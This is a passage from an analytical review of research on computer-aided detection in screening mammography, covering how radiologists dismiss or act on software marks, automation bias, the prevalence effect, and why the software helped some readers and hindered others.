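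Counts from ordinary practice fit this range. Schwartz, Hillis and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation time for screening mammography*, counted the marks on 1,832 screening mammograms that ten radiologists had read at a Texas cancer centre. The mammograms had an average of 2.8 marks and a maximum of 17, and only 22% had none.

A reader who recalled every woman with a mark would therefore recall 78% of all women screened, whereas American radiologists normally recall around 9%. Acting on one mark in twenty could add 140 recalls per 1,000 women and more than double the recall rate. To keep to the usual rate of about 23 recalls for each cancer found, a reader has to select marks of which one in 23 is a missed cancer, when only one in 2,000 of all marks is. The selected marks must be nearly 90 times as likely as the average mark to be a missed cancer, and the same reader has just looked at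 the film and failed to report those cancers.

Readers therefore have to dismiss nearly all the marks. Those in Freer and Ulissey's Texas practice dismissed 97.4% of them, according to *Modern Breast Cancer Detection*.

Radiologists do seem to look at the marks before dismissing them. Schwartz and colleagues found that each additional mark lengthened the reading by about 4%, or five seconds on a two-minute reading, which went against their suspicion that radiologists disregard the marks when there are many. At that pace, checking 2,800 marks takes about four hours and finds one extra cancer at best. The researchers adjusted for breast density and the number of images, but they could not be certain that the radiologists spent the extra time on the marks. A complicated breast may both get more marks and take longer to read.

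A less likely explanation is that radiologists dismiss marks because they have worked out the odds. In *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?*, Branch, Williams and colleagues (2022) gave 28 radiologists problems without images. Each problem stated how common cancer was, how often an imaginary CAD system flagged mammograms with and without cancer, and whether it had flagged a particular woman's mammogram. The radiologists then estimated the chance that she had cancer.

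Suppose that five women in 1,000 have cancer, and that the system flags 95% of mammograms with cancer and 50% of those without. It will flag about five women with cancer and 498 without, so a flagged woman has just under a 1% chance of having cancer. Across all the problems, the radiologists' estimates were too high by an average of 30 percentage points, and their answers did not change significantly with how common cancer was. If they overestimated the chance of cancer this much when they saw real marks, they would recall far more women than they do. Presumably they dismiss a real mark because they look at the marked spot and see nothing that worries them.

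### How many correct marks readers dismissed

Readers are right to dismiss most marks, and the totals from clinics can't show how many dismissals are wrong. If a reader dismisses a mark on a real cancer, nobody diagnoses the cancer at that point, so it is missing from the totals in a study like Freer and Ulissey's. To measure how often readers wrongly dismiss marks, researchers need films on which they already know where the cancer is.

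Robert Nishikawa of the University of Chicago argued in AuntMinnie's *Flawed methodology invalidates many breast CAD studies* that researchers should study the cancers radiologists miss, because CAD cannot affect the others. To test CAD on such cancers, Nishikawa, Schmidt and colleagues (2012), in *Clinically missed cancer*, had eight radiologists read 300 film examinations with and without it. In 66 of these examinations, the original radiologist had missed a cancer. On average, the eight radiologists ignored 71% of the correct marks.

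If the remaining 29% is a fair estimate of *a*, we can use it in place of one half in the reconstruction of the FDA's figure. Sensitivity with CAD is then 84.5% instead of 88%, before subtracting any cancers that readers miss because they rely on the software.

The marks did have some effect in this experiment. Sensitivity rose by 9.9%, but the recall rate rose by 12.1%, so much of the gain may have come from radiologists being more willing to recall patients. A score that resembles the AUC, but gives credit only when the reader points to the right spot, rose from 0.641 to 0.659, just short of statistical significance. Nishikawa and colleagues saw the 71% as a sign of how much more CAD could achieve if radiologists learned to recognize a correct mark.

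Elodia Cole and her colleagues at the Medical University of South Carolina found an even weaker response. They took digital mammograms from a large American trial that had not used CAD, and ran two commercial programs on them. Fourteen radiologists read 300 cases with one program and 15 others read a different 300 with the other. Half the cases in each set were cancers. Each radiologist rated a case, looked at the marks, and rated it again. Yee (2014), in *CAD with digital mammo doesn't improve radiologist performance*, gives the results:

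| | Cancers the software marked | Sensitivity before and after marks | Specificity before and after marks | Cases with no change in rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iCAD SecondLook | 75% | 49%, 51% | 89%, 87% | 97.6% |
| R2 ImageChecker Cenova | 73% | 51%, 53% | 87%, 86% | 98% |

These readers missed about half the cancers, so they had plenty of room to improve. With SecondLook, the software marked 75% of the cancers and the readers found 49% unaided. Even if every cancer they found was also marked, at least 26% were marked but missed unaided. Sensitivity rose by two points, so the marks led readers to detect at most about one in 13 of those cancers. The same calculation for ImageChecker gives one in 11. Both results are approximate, because the published percentages are rounded and because a reader could also have lowered a rating after seeing the marks.

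Marks can change more decisions than this. *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* reports an experiment in which 19 radiologists read 120 cases, including 31 earlier mammograms of women who later had interval cancers. With CAD, they recalled 42.1% of the cancers, up from 32.2% without it, and 23.9% of the women without cancer, up from 16.9%. On the simple bell-curve model, the AUC works out to 0.64 both with and without the software, so the marks made these radiologists recall more women without making them better at telling cancer from normal tissue.

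### Why readers recalled marked cancers more often

A British study seems at first to contradict this. *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions* (Gilbert, Astley and colleagues, 2008) analyzed 315 cancer cases and 861 normal ones from screening in 1996. Readers who had not seen the films before read them as usual, checked the software's marks, and then decided whom to recall. Their version of ImageChecker drew larger marks where it calculated a higher probability of cancer.

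| | Share recalled |
|---|---|
| Normal cases with at least one mark | 40 of 555 (7%) |
| Normal cases with no mark | 5 of 306 (2%) |
| Cancers with a mark on the cancer | 97 of 119 (82%) |
| Cancers with no mark on the cancer | 29 of 193 (15%) |
| Cancers marked as masses, large mark | 49 of 52 (94%) |
| Cancers marked as masses, small mark | 17 of 24 (71%) |

Readers in the British study recalled 82% of the correctly marked cancers, whereas Nishikawa's radiologists ignored 71% of correct marks. The results are compatible because the studies selected cancers differently. Nishikawa chose cancers that a radiologist had already missed. In the British study, the original readers had found 80 of the 119 marked cancers in 1996 without software. Most of the cancers recalled in that study were therefore probably ones that a reader would have recalled anyway.

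The software and the reader detect cancers from the same signs, so they will tend to pick the same ones even if neither affects the other. In an invented set of 100 cancers, 50 are obvious and 50 are faint. A reader who never sees the software's output recalls 90% of the obvious ones and 10% of the faint ones. The software marks 90% of the obvious ones and 30% of the faint ones. The reader then recalls 42 of the 60 marked cancers (70%) and eight of the 40 unmarked ones (20%). That is a recall rate three and a half times as high for marked cancers, even though the reader never saw the marks.

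Part of the difference comes from how the British researchers classified marks. They counted a mark as correct only if the 1996 film showed at least minimal signs of cancer at that spot. The cancers without a correct mark therefore included some that nobody could have seen in 1996, among them tumours diagnosed more than three years later.

Mark size has the same problem, because a mass that looks more like cancer both gets a larger mark and worries the reader more. Gilbert and colleagues acknowledged that they could not separate the effect of mark size from that of the cancer's appearance unless readers went through all the films again with marks of a single size. Cancers that the software marked as calcifications were not recalled more often when the marks were larger. The researchers suggested that readers may recall calcifications whatever the mark's size because they think a biopsy is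 needed anyway.

A better test of influence is to show readers the same films with and without marks. Alberdi and colleagues describe such an experiment with 50 British readers. When the marks were visible, readers were more likely to examine the marked lesions and to consider them malignant. The marks therefore have some influence, but the software tended to mark the cancers that readers would have recalled without it and to miss the ones they would have missed, which left few decisions for a correct mark to change.

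### Overlooking a cancer and misjudging it

CAD was meant to correct oversights, not misjudgments, and researchers can tell the two apart by tracking the reader's eyes. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* (Wu and Wolfe, 2019) describes a classification that Kundel, Nodine and Carmody developed from chest X-rays on which clinicians had missed small growths in the lung. In a search error, the eyes never land on the growth. In a recognition error, they land on it only briefly. In a decision error, the reader looks at it for a long time, or comes back to it, and still does not report it. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* separates recognition errors from decision errors at 600 milliseconds of looking.

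In the chest study, about 30% of the misses were search errors, 25% recognition errors and 45% decision errors. Wolfe (2016), in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, writes that researchers have traditionally found the three types about equally common, including in breast images. A mark can clearly help with a search error, and perhaps with a recognition error if it makes the reader look for longer. Together, these two types account for between a half and two thirds of misses, in line with the FDA's estimate that half were oversights.

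Nishikawa's radiologists acted on a smaller share than that. His experiment did not show which kinds of error they had made, but the likely reason for the shortfall is that a reader whom a mark sends to a spot they never looked at must still decide whether it is cancer. Overlooked cancers are often faint, and the reader has seen thousands of marks on similar shadows that turned out to be nothing. So even after the mark corrects the search error, the reader may make a decision error about the same lesion.

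Some readers also use the marks as a second opinion, which the manufacturers did not intend. Alberdi and colleagues quote one reader who would recall a case that they would probably have let go without the mark. A mark can correct a misjudgment in this way, but a false mark can also lead a reader to recall a healthy woman, and a missing mark can seem reassuring.

### People miss more of what is rare

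People are more likely to miss what they are searching for when it is rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) cites a laboratory experiment in which volunteers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. According to one influential account, people who expect to find nothing give up the search sooner and demand stronger evidence before they say that a target is there.

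Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested for the effect in a working clinic. Over nine months, they added 100 cases, half of them cancers, to the normal workload of 14 radiologists at a Boston hospital. This raised the share of cases with cancer only from about 0.3% to 1%, and no radiologist reported noticing anything unusual. The radiologists missed 15 of the 50 added cancers, or 30%. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a single session of about three hours and missed 12% of the cancers. Each of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic was found by at least one of the six, and seven were found by all six.

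Apart from the difference in the number of cancers, the radiologists in the session knew that they were in a study and that no patient depended on their answers. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made them less careful, so rarity remains the best explanation. The false alarm rate was also lower in the clinic, at 20% compared with 27% in the session. The difference was not significant, but it is in the direction one would expect if the radiologists demanded more evidence in the clinic. Wolfe suggests that rarity may account for perhaps half of the cancers missed in screening.

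The inserted cases came with CAD marks, so the software did not prevent the effect. The effect may also apply to the marks. About one woman in 200 at screening has cancer, but at most one mark in 2,000 is on a cancer the reader has missed. If readers demand more evidence when useful marks are rare, they will dismiss more correct marks in a clinic than in an experiment. Cancers made up 22% of Nishikawa's cases and half of Cole's, so even the low values of a in those experiments may be too high for ordinary screening.

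Over two months of training, Gilbert and colleagues gave readers practice sets in which the share of cancers fell from 25% to 5%, so that the readers would learn to dismiss marks as they would need to in real screening. Readers need that habit to keep recalls down, but it also makes it easier to dismiss the one mark in a month that is right.

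## What happens when the software leaves a cancer unmarked?

Readers who use CAD are more likely to miss an unmarked cancer than readers who see the same mammogram without it. In experiments in Britain and the United States, readers with CAD recalled between a fifth and a half fewer of these cancers. The formula for sensitivity with CAD includes these losses as l, which the calculations behind the approval set to zero.

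Unmarked cancers are common enough to matter. Batchelor (2006), in *Breast CAD put to the test in high-volume community practice*, reported that the software at one American practice failed to mark 34 of 341 cancers, or 10%. The software missed more in a test by Stamatia Destounis, the Rochester radiologist who criticised Fenton's first study, marking 74% of cancers, according to Diagnostic Imaging. It marked 90% of calcifications but only 61% of masses and 44% of architectural distortions, where the normal pattern of breast tissue is pulled out of shape.

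### A test set full of the software's misses

Eugenio Alberdi and his colleagues at City University in London treat the reader and the software as two parts of one system. To predict how often such a system fails, they needed to know how often readers make a mistake when the software has already made one. An earlier British trial of ImageChecker had too few examples of software mistakes, because the software had missed only about 16 cancers. *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) describes the experiment they designed to collect more.

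The researchers put together 60 cases, 30 of them cancers, using films that R2 Technology supplied from the collection it used to train its software. The software had marked the cancer correctly in only 10 of the 30. In 11 others it had put marks only in the wrong places, and in the remaining 9 it had put no marks. To keep readers from suspecting that the software was performing unusually badly, the researchers used the same number of cases as in each set of the earlier trial, with similar numbers of cancers and correctly marked cancers.

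The twenty readers came from three British screening centres, and all had taken part in the earlier trial. They had the films on a viewer and a paper printout with the software's marks, and were told to look at the films as usual before turning to the printout. They recorded only one decision per case, so the results do not show whether they had decided before they saw the marks.

The 20 readers in Alberdi and colleagues' study recalled only 52% of the cancers, whereas readers using CAD in the earlier trial had recalled 76%. Either the software had misled the 20 readers or the films were unusually hard. To find out which, the researchers added a comparison they had not planned, recruiting 19 other readers to go through the same films without the software's output.

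| | With CAD (20 readers) | Without CAD (19 readers) |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, all 30 cancers | 52% | 68% |
| 10 cancers with a correct mark | 81% | 90% |
| 11 cancers with marks only elsewhere | 53% | 66% |
| 9 cancers in cases with no marks | 21% | 46% |
| Specificity, 30 normal cases | 90% | 86% |

The difficulty of the films does not explain the gap between the groups, although even the unaided readers missed about a third of the cancers. The gap was widest for the nine cancers in cases with no marks. The average reader recalled about four of these without CAD and about two with it.

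Some of the cancers may have been impossible to see. Six of the most experienced readers from the unaided group looked at all 30 again, knowing where each cancer was, and could not make out some of them even with a magnifying glass. Alberdi and colleagues judged that six of the cancers were probably invisible on a mammogram and repeated the analysis with those six counted as normal cases. Sensitivity was then 61% with CAD and 73% without. Among the remaining cancers, it was 33% with CAD and 54% without in cases with no marks, and 55% and 67% in cases where the software had marked only other areas.

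The recalculated figures are fairer. Two of the six doubtful cancers were cases that no reader with CAD recalled, although six unaided readers recalled one and four recalled the other. If nobody could see the cancer, those unaided readers must have been responding to something else on the film. This happens quite often. In *CAD in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2008) examined the paper forms from the earlier trial, on which readers had drawn the spots that worried them. In about 13.5% of the decisions to recall a woman with one of the less obvious cancers, the reader had marked the wrong spot.

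In the recalculation, the most striking result depends on only five cancers, because four of the six doubtful cancers left out came from the cases with no marks. With five cancers, the difference between 33% and 54% is about one cancer per reader. The difference was highly significant in a test that compared the readers, so other readers would probably do much the same with those five films, but it is less certain that they would do the same with five other films.

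### What else could explain the gap

The researchers could not assign readers to the two groups at random, because they thought of the second group only after seeing the results of the first. One group may therefore have been better at reading mammograms. The group with CAD would be expected to be the better one, because it had 12 radiologists and the other had six. Yet it also recalled fewer of the cancers that CAD had marked correctly. That difference was small enough to be chance, and missing marks can't explain it, but it may mean that the readers with CAD were less inclined to recall anyone.

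Readers also recalled fewer of the unmarked normal cases with CAD, 6% compared with 12% without it. If unaided readers had become that reluctant to recall but could still tell cancer from normal tissue as well as before, the simple bell-curve model predicts that they would have found about 32% of the nine cancers instead of 46%. The readers with CAD found 21%. So greater reluctance to recall could explain a little over half of the drop, and a poorer ability to tell cancer from normal tissue would explain the rest. The absence of marks may have made readers more reluctant. But readers with CAD also recalled fewer of the marked normal cases, so some of the reluctance probably has another source.

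A more serious limit is that the readers knew the software from the earlier trial, in which it had missed about three cancers in ten. In the new set it missed two in three. Each set of 60 cases in the earlier trial had included between seven and 13 with no marks, of which only one or two were cancers. The new set had 27 cases with no marks, and nine were cancers. Readers who had learned to expect a normal breast when the printout was blank could no longer rely on that pattern. The experiment shows what can happen when software gets much worse and nobody warns its users, so it probably exaggerates the losses in ordinary use. The high proportion of cancers was also artificial, but both groups read the same films, so it does not explain the difference between the groups.

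Several readers did not notice how bad the software had become. Only ten of the 20 filled in the questionnaire afterwards. Four of those ten thought the software had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, and eight thought the cases were as easy as the earlier ones or easier. Five found the marks more useful than in the earlier trial because there were fewer distracting ones. A reader can recognize most false marks at a glance, but notices a missing mark only after finding the cancer without it. In a clinic, readers learn that a cancer was missed only months or years later, if at all. They are therefore likely to judge the software mainly by its false marks, and may think it has improved when it marks less of everything.

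### American experiments with the same readers in both conditions

Stephen Taplin and his colleagues at Group Health Cooperative, a health system in Seattle, avoided two of these problems. The same 19 radiologists read every case both with and without CAD, in sessions six months apart, so differences in skill between groups could not affect the result. The researchers also sampled the cases at random from more than 56,000 screening mammograms, rather than choosing ones the software had failed on. *Technology can't replace doctors' judgment in reading mammograms* (Medical Xpress, 2006) calls theirs the first CAD study to do so.

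Of the 341 women in the sample, 114 stayed free of cancer for two years, 114 had a cancer diagnosis within one year, and 113 had one in the year after that. Patient Care Online's *For Mammogram's Meaning, Radiologists Reign Over Computer* gives the sensitivities for cancers diagnosed within one year:

| | Without CAD | With CAD |
|---|---|---|
| All cancers | 63.2% | 62.0% |
| Visible and marked | 82.7% | 83.1% |
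| Visible but unmarked | 37.4% | 30.1% |

With CAD, the radiologists missed about one in five of the unmarked cancers they had found without it, and they found almost no additional marked cancers. The pattern was similar for cancers diagnosed in the second year, and the difference between marked and unmarked cancers was statistically significant. The loss was much smaller than the British loss for cases with no marks, as expected when the software fails at its normal rate. However, two thirds of the women in the sample had cancer, so this was still far from ordinary screening.

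"This study shows that it is hard to ignore the technology," Taplin said, according to Medical Xpress. He thought the radiologists might have been deferring to the software, even though its makers tell them not to.

The rise in specificity, from 72% without CAD to 75% with it, supports him. If readers had used the marks only to add recalls, as the directions require, specificity could not have risen. The British readers also recalled fewer normal cases with CAD, and the difference was statistically significant among cases with no marks. Readers in both experiments seem to have decided some cases differently because the software had marked nothing.

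Taplin's figures allow a rough estimate of how many cancers radiologists miss because the software left them unmarked. If the software leaves between 10% and 26% of cancers unmarked, as in the practice that Batchelor described and in Destounis's test, a loss of 7.3 percentage points on those cancers comes to between 0.7 and 1.9 of every hundred cancers. Acting on one in ten of the useful marks would gain 1.5 per hundred, which is within that range, so gains and losses could roughly cancel. That fits the flat totals from American practice. Losses of this size are too small to explain the six-point drop among Lehman's 107 radiologists, which is another reason to suspect that differences between sites produced much of it.

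A third group of researchers controlled how accurate the marks were. Zheng (2001), in *Soft-copy mammographic readings with different computer-assisted detection cuing environments*, had seven radiologists read 120 cases containing 57 masses and 38 clusters of calcifications. The radiologists read the cases once without marks and four more times with different sets of marks. Each set covered either 90% or 50% of the lesions and averaged either 0.5 or two false marks per image, which would be two or eight false marks on a standard four-image examination.

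The most accurate marks significantly improved the radiologists' performance, and performance fell as the marks became less accurate. The radiologists also missed more lesions in unmarked areas when the marks covered fewer lesions and when there were more false marks. This fits poorly with the idea that readers rely on software only as much as it deserves. Readers ought to search the unmarked areas more carefully when half the lesions have no mark, but these radiologists either didn't or didn't do so enough. Like the readers in Britain, they may not have realised how much the marks had changed. The false marks may also have taken time and attention they needed for the rest of the image.

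But readers don't all respond to marks in the same way. Poller, Zheng and colleagues describe one reader who ignored every marked region in these images and reported only unmarked areas as suspicious.

### Searching less, or dismissing a lesion already seen

Automation bias is psychologists' term for the tendency to favour an automated system's output over one's own judgment. One form of it is the error of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system has raised no alarm. In experiments by the psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues, students did simulated aviation tasks with an imperfect automated aid, and when it failed they made more errors than students who worked without one. Alberdi and colleagues point out in their handbook chapter that the students could also have checked instruments they knew to be completely reliable, whereas a mammogram reader has only the films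 and the software's output. An error of omission in mammography is therefore harder to recognize at the time.

Alberdi and colleagues propose two explanations for the missed cancers. Readers who see no marks may search less carefully or stop sooner, and so never notice the cancer. Or they may notice it but be unsure what it is, and take the absence of a mark as a sign that it is harmless.

There is fairly direct evidence that readers sometimes dismiss a lesion they have noticed because the software didn't mark it. The chapter cites researchers who watched readers at work and saw some treat a missing mark as a reason not to recall the patient. Destounis described the same thing in American practice. She told Diagnostic Imaging that when radiologists see something on only one of the two views of a breast and are unsure about it, the software may lead them to decide against further tests. She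 added that the software itself sometimes marks a cancer on only one view. These accounts don't show how often readers dismiss lesions this way, or what share of missed cancers results from it.

The chapter adds a subtler possibility, in which a reader using CAD misses a cancer without cancelling a recall or breaking any instruction. Suppose a reader working alone would recall a woman because of a faint shadow. With CAD, the same reader knows the marks are coming and provisionally lets the shadow pass, expecting the software to mark it if it matters. No mark appears, so the provisional decision stands, and the reader misses a cancer they would have caught alone.

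The forms from the earlier British trial give some evidence on whether readers using CAD search less thoroughly or see lesions and play them down. Readers had recorded the position of each suspicious area and rated how suspicious it looked from one to five. Alberdi and colleagues looked at the 34 visible signs of cancer that the software had left unmarked or labelled as the wrong type. With CAD, the share that readers noted fell by 4.7 percentage points, and the share that they rated three or higher fell by 3.7 points. If readers had mostly been seeing these lesions and playing them down, the share rated one or two should have risen, but it fell by about one point. This suggests that readers searched less thoroughly, but the evidence is weak because a reader who looks at a lesion and dismisses it may not draw it on the form.

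Eye tracking can show whether the reader looked at the lesion. If readers search less, their eyes should cover less of the image and never reach the additional cancers they miss (search errors). If they dismiss what they see, their eyes should rest on those cancers for a long time (decision errors).

Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe (2012), in *When and Why Might a Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) System Interfere with Visual Search?*, tracked the eyes of 47 untrained volunteers as they looked for a target in noisy artificial images. A simulated CAD system helped some of them by marking 75% of the targets and 10% of the distractors. In one experiment, where the marks showed where a target might be, the volunteers with marks did better overall, but they missed unmarked targets more often than volunteers without marks missed equivalent ones. They also looked at less of each image, as the first explanation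 predicts.

In their other experiment, the marks gave information about what an item was instead of where to look. The volunteers with marks again looked at less of each image, but they did not miss significantly more of the unmarked targets, so looking at less of an image is not always enough to cause misses. The volunteers were also not radiologists, whose search habits may be harder to disturb after reading thousands of mammograms. Nor did they have experience of ambiguous lesions, so the study was unlikely to detect the kind of second-guessing that Destounis described.

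*Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, a study of radiologists reading chest X-rays, notes that many researchers have measured how CAD changes accuracy and reading time, but few have measured how it changes the way radiologists search an image.

A better test for mammography would track readers' eyes, record their decisions before and after the marks appear, and compare them with readers who expect no marks. If readers cancel recalls after seeing no mark, they are dismissing lesions they had already found. If their first decisions are already worse than those of the readers who expect no marks, they are either searching less or letting doubtful lesions pass because they expect help. Eye tracking could distinguish these two explanations, because only readers who let a doubtful lesion pass would have looked at the cancer for any length of time.

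### The claim on the label

AuntMinnie reported that by October 2002 ImageChecker's makers could claim that it reduced missed cancers by at least 33.6%. In Taplin's experiment, radiologists missed 36.8% of the cancers diagnosed within a year when they read without CAD and 38.0% when they read with it. The difference is negligible, so the experiment showed nothing close to the claimed reduction. With CAD, the share of visible cancers that radiologists missed fell from 17.3% to 16.9% among those the software marked and rose from 62.6% to 69.9% among those it left unmarked.

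The label's warning not to be dissuaded by a missing mark is sound advice for a reader who has seen a lesion and is unsure about it, but it doesn't help a reader who searched less carefully and has no finding to follow up. Taplin and colleagues recommended training radiologists on the kinds of lesion the software tends to leave unmarked (masses, asymmetries and architectural distortions). Such training would at least give readers something specific to look for when there are no marks, though the experiment did not test whether it would work.

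## Does the same advice help some readers and hinder others?

In a British trial, 50 readers interpreted the same mammograms with and without CAD and did equally well both ways. Researchers who reanalysed the data concluded that CAD had slightly helped most readers with the easier cancers, but that the six best readers had missed more of the hard ones when they used it. The loss among the best readers is more worrying but less certain, since it is based on about 13 decisions.

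### A trial that found no average effect

Taylor, Champness and colleagues (2005), in *Impact of computer-aided detection prompts on the sensitivity and specificity*, tested ImageChecker on 30 radiologists, 15 radiographers trained to read films and five other breast clinicians. The 180 cases included 60 cancers. Screening had found 40 of these, and the other 20 were interval cancers that a panel later judged the original readers to have missed. Every reader read every case twice, once with the software's marks and once without, in random order. Alberdi and colleagues report that the two readings were at least a week apart.

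The readers recalled 75.3% of the cancers without CAD and 75.8% with it. They recalled 18.3% of the women without cancer when reading without CAD and 18.2% with it.

Taylor and colleagues then tried a set of films chosen to favour the software. It contained 44 cancers that a reader had previously missed, and the researchers gave preference to cancers that CAD had marked. Among 35 readers, sensitivity rose from 78% to 81% and specificity from 86% to 87%. Neither rise was quite statistically significant.

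### One decision in six changed

*Use of computer-aided detection (CAD) tools in screening mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2005) tested the obvious explanation for these results, that readers ignored the marks. It compared each reader's two decisions about the same woman in the 180-case set. The decisions differed in 1,505 of 8,974 pairs (17%).

| | Right only with CAD | Right only without CAD | Net change |
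|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers with a correct mark | 147 | 113 | +34 |
| Unmarked cancers | 73 | 89 | −16 |
| Normal cases with no marks | 103 | 42 | +61 |
| Normal cases with marks | 443 | 495 | −52 |

Many of these changes must be ordinary inconsistency. A reader who sees the same doubtful film twice will sometimes recall the woman after one reading but not the other, even if nothing else has changed. The trial couldn't measure how often this happens, because nobody read the films twice under the same conditions.

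The first row includes 113 cases in which a reader recalled a cancer without help and then missed it when the software had marked it correctly. A correct mark should rarely cause a miss, so most of these reversals, and many of the 147 improvements, probably came from readers' inconsistency.

This affects estimates of how often readers act on a useful mark. Without CAD, readers missed correctly marked cancers 314 times. If all 147 improvements were due to the marks, readers acted on 47% of the useful ones, close to the half assumed in the reconstruction of the FDA's figure. But the net improvement was only 34, or 11%, about what Elodia Cole's American experiment found.

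Readers were also inconsistent about which women with cancer they recalled because of the wrong spot. Alberdi and colleagues counted 196 such recalls without CAD and 196 with it, but the same reader made this mistake about the same woman both times in only 78 cases.

Inconsistency can't explain the whole table, however, because decisions tended to improve where the software was right and get worse where it was wrong. If readers had been changing their minds at random, the balance between better and worse decisions should have been the same in both cases. For cancers, the difference has a p-value of 0.03, meaning that chance alone would produce one at least as large about 3% of the time. That p-value is too low, because the test treats hundreds of decisions about the same 60 cancers as independent. When the researchers compared cancers instead of individual decisions, the p-value was 0.045.

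The marks influenced readers only a little. For every 100 decisions about a cancer, readers gained about 1.1 correct recalls where the software had marked the cancer and lost about 0.5 where it had not. The clearest effect was on normal cases with no marks, where the rate of false recalls fell from 15.5% to 9.7%, so the absence of marks seems to have reassured readers correctly in these cases.

### Sorting the readers and the cancers

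Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions*, asked whether the effect of CAD depended on the reader and the mammogram, so they needed a measure of each.

The difficulty of a cancer, *d*, is the share of readers who missed it without CAD. Eighteen of the 60 cancers had a difficulty of 0 because all 50 readers found them. The average difficulty was 0.24.

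A reader's skill, *s*, is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, again measured without CAD. A reader with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 85% scores 0.65. A perfect reader would score 1, and someone who recalled women at random would score about 0, however many they recalled. The 50 readers ranged from 0.37 to 0.76. The score measures accuracy on one set of films, whereas researchers have compared users of newer software by years of experience.

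The team then fitted two logistic regressions, equations that estimate a probability from other measurements. One estimates the probability that a reader of skill *s* recalls a cancer of difficulty *d* without CAD, and the other estimates it with CAD. To choose the terms in each equation, the team started with a constant and added or removed terms built from *d* and *s*, keeping a term only if it improved the fit by more than a fixed penalty for complexity. Both final equations include a term that combines difficulty and skill, so a change in difficulty can affect skilled and less skilled readers differently.

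The estimated effect of CAD is the difference between the two:

effect(d, s) = chance of recall with CAD − chance of recall without CAD

The chance of recall with CAD minus the chance without it also equals the chance that CAD helps minus the chance that it hinders. Both chances of recall include the chance that the reader recalls the cancer both times, which cancels in the subtraction. This leaves the chance that they recall it only with CAD minus the chance that they recall it only without. Random changes of mind also cancel, as long as they are equally likely in both directions.

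The equations estimate that CAD raised the chance of recall from 66% to 75% for a reader with a skill of 0.51 and a cancer with a difficulty of 0.28. They estimate that it lowered the chance from 74% to 51% for a reader with a skill of 0.76 and a cancer that half the readers missed. These are the largest gain and loss the equations give for the full set of cancers. The estimated loss is at the very top of the skill range, where there were hardly any readers to base an estimate on.

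Povyakalo and colleagues therefore went back to the actual decisions. They looked at a map of the estimated effects, drew one line at a skill of 0.65 and another at a difficulty of 0.5, and compared the groups on either side. Without CAD, the groups performed as follows:

| | 45 easier cancers | 15 harder cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Found by the 44 less skilled readers | 89.8% | 29.3% |
| Found by the 6 most skilled readers | 92.2% | 40.4% |
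| Marked correctly by the software | 82.2% | 26.7% |

With CAD, the sensitivity of the 44 less skilled readers on the easier cancers rose by 1.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 2.8). The sensitivity of the six most skilled readers on the harder cancers fell by 14.5 points (3.4 to 25.7).

### How opposite effects average out

The loss is nine times as large as the gain, but it affects far fewer decisions. The 44 readers and 45 easier cancers make 1,980 pairs, and a rise of 0.016 adds about 32 correct recalls. The six readers and 15 harder cancers make only 90 pairs, and a fall of 0.145 removes about 13. If CAD made no difference to the remaining 930 pairs, the net gain is 19 recalls out of 3,000 pairs, or +0.006, which would appear as no effect in a trial's results.

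Treating the other pairs as zero is a simplification, but it fits the data. Across all the cancers, 220 decisions were right only with CAD and 202 were right only without it, a net gain of 18.

The average effect of CAD depends on who takes part. On the same assumptions, it would have been a 1.2-percentage-point rise in sensitivity if only the 44 less skilled readers had taken part, and a 3.6-point fall if only the six best had. The average also depends on the mix of cancers, and the trial had an unusually large share of difficult ones.

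Computer aids can affect patients even when their average effect is zero. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) point out in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* that an aid can improve most doctors' work while making some doctors worse, or reduce the risk for some patients while increasing it for others. If the reanalysis is right, CAD benefited women whose cancers were easier to detect and left women with harder cancers worse off. That is a poor trade-off in a country with double reading, where a second reader will probably find an easier cancer that the first one misses. Readers without CAD found 90% of the easier cancers but only 31% of the harder ones.

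### Two checkers that fail on the same cases

Several members of the City University team came from reliability engineering, where it is common to have two components check the same thing. The second component is useful only if it works when the first one fails. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, applied this idea to CAD. If the reader first searches the film without being influenced by the software, then:

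chance that both miss = chance that the software misses × chance that the reader misses + covariance

The covariance is positive if cancers that are hard for the software also tend to be hard for the reader, and zero if the two difficulties are unrelated.

In the British trial, the software missed 25% of the cancers, and readers without CAD missed 24.7% on average. If their misses had been unrelated, the software and the reader would both have missed about 6% of the cancers, but they both missed 14.3%. The software therefore marked only 42% of the cancers that readers missed, although it marked 75% of all the cancers. Burhenne and colleagues' figure of 77% covered only the misses that a panel thought worth recalling.

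The table of easier and harder cancers shows the same pattern. The software marked 37 of the 45 easier ones but only four of the 15 harder ones. (Elsewhere in the paper, the total number marked is 45 instead of 41. Even if the other four were all among the harder cancers, the software would have marked just over half of those.)

This overlap suggests why skilled readers might lose more. On an easier cancer, the software usually marks the right spot, which can help a reader who would otherwise have missed it. On a harder cancer, it usually leaves the right spot unmarked, which can mislead only a reader who would have found the cancer alone. Alberdi and colleagues cite a similar result for spelling and grammar checkers, whose misses did more harm to the work of people with better language skills. But this explanation is incomplete, because the less skilled readers found 29% of the harder cancers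 without help, so they could also have done worse with the software, yet they showed no clear loss.

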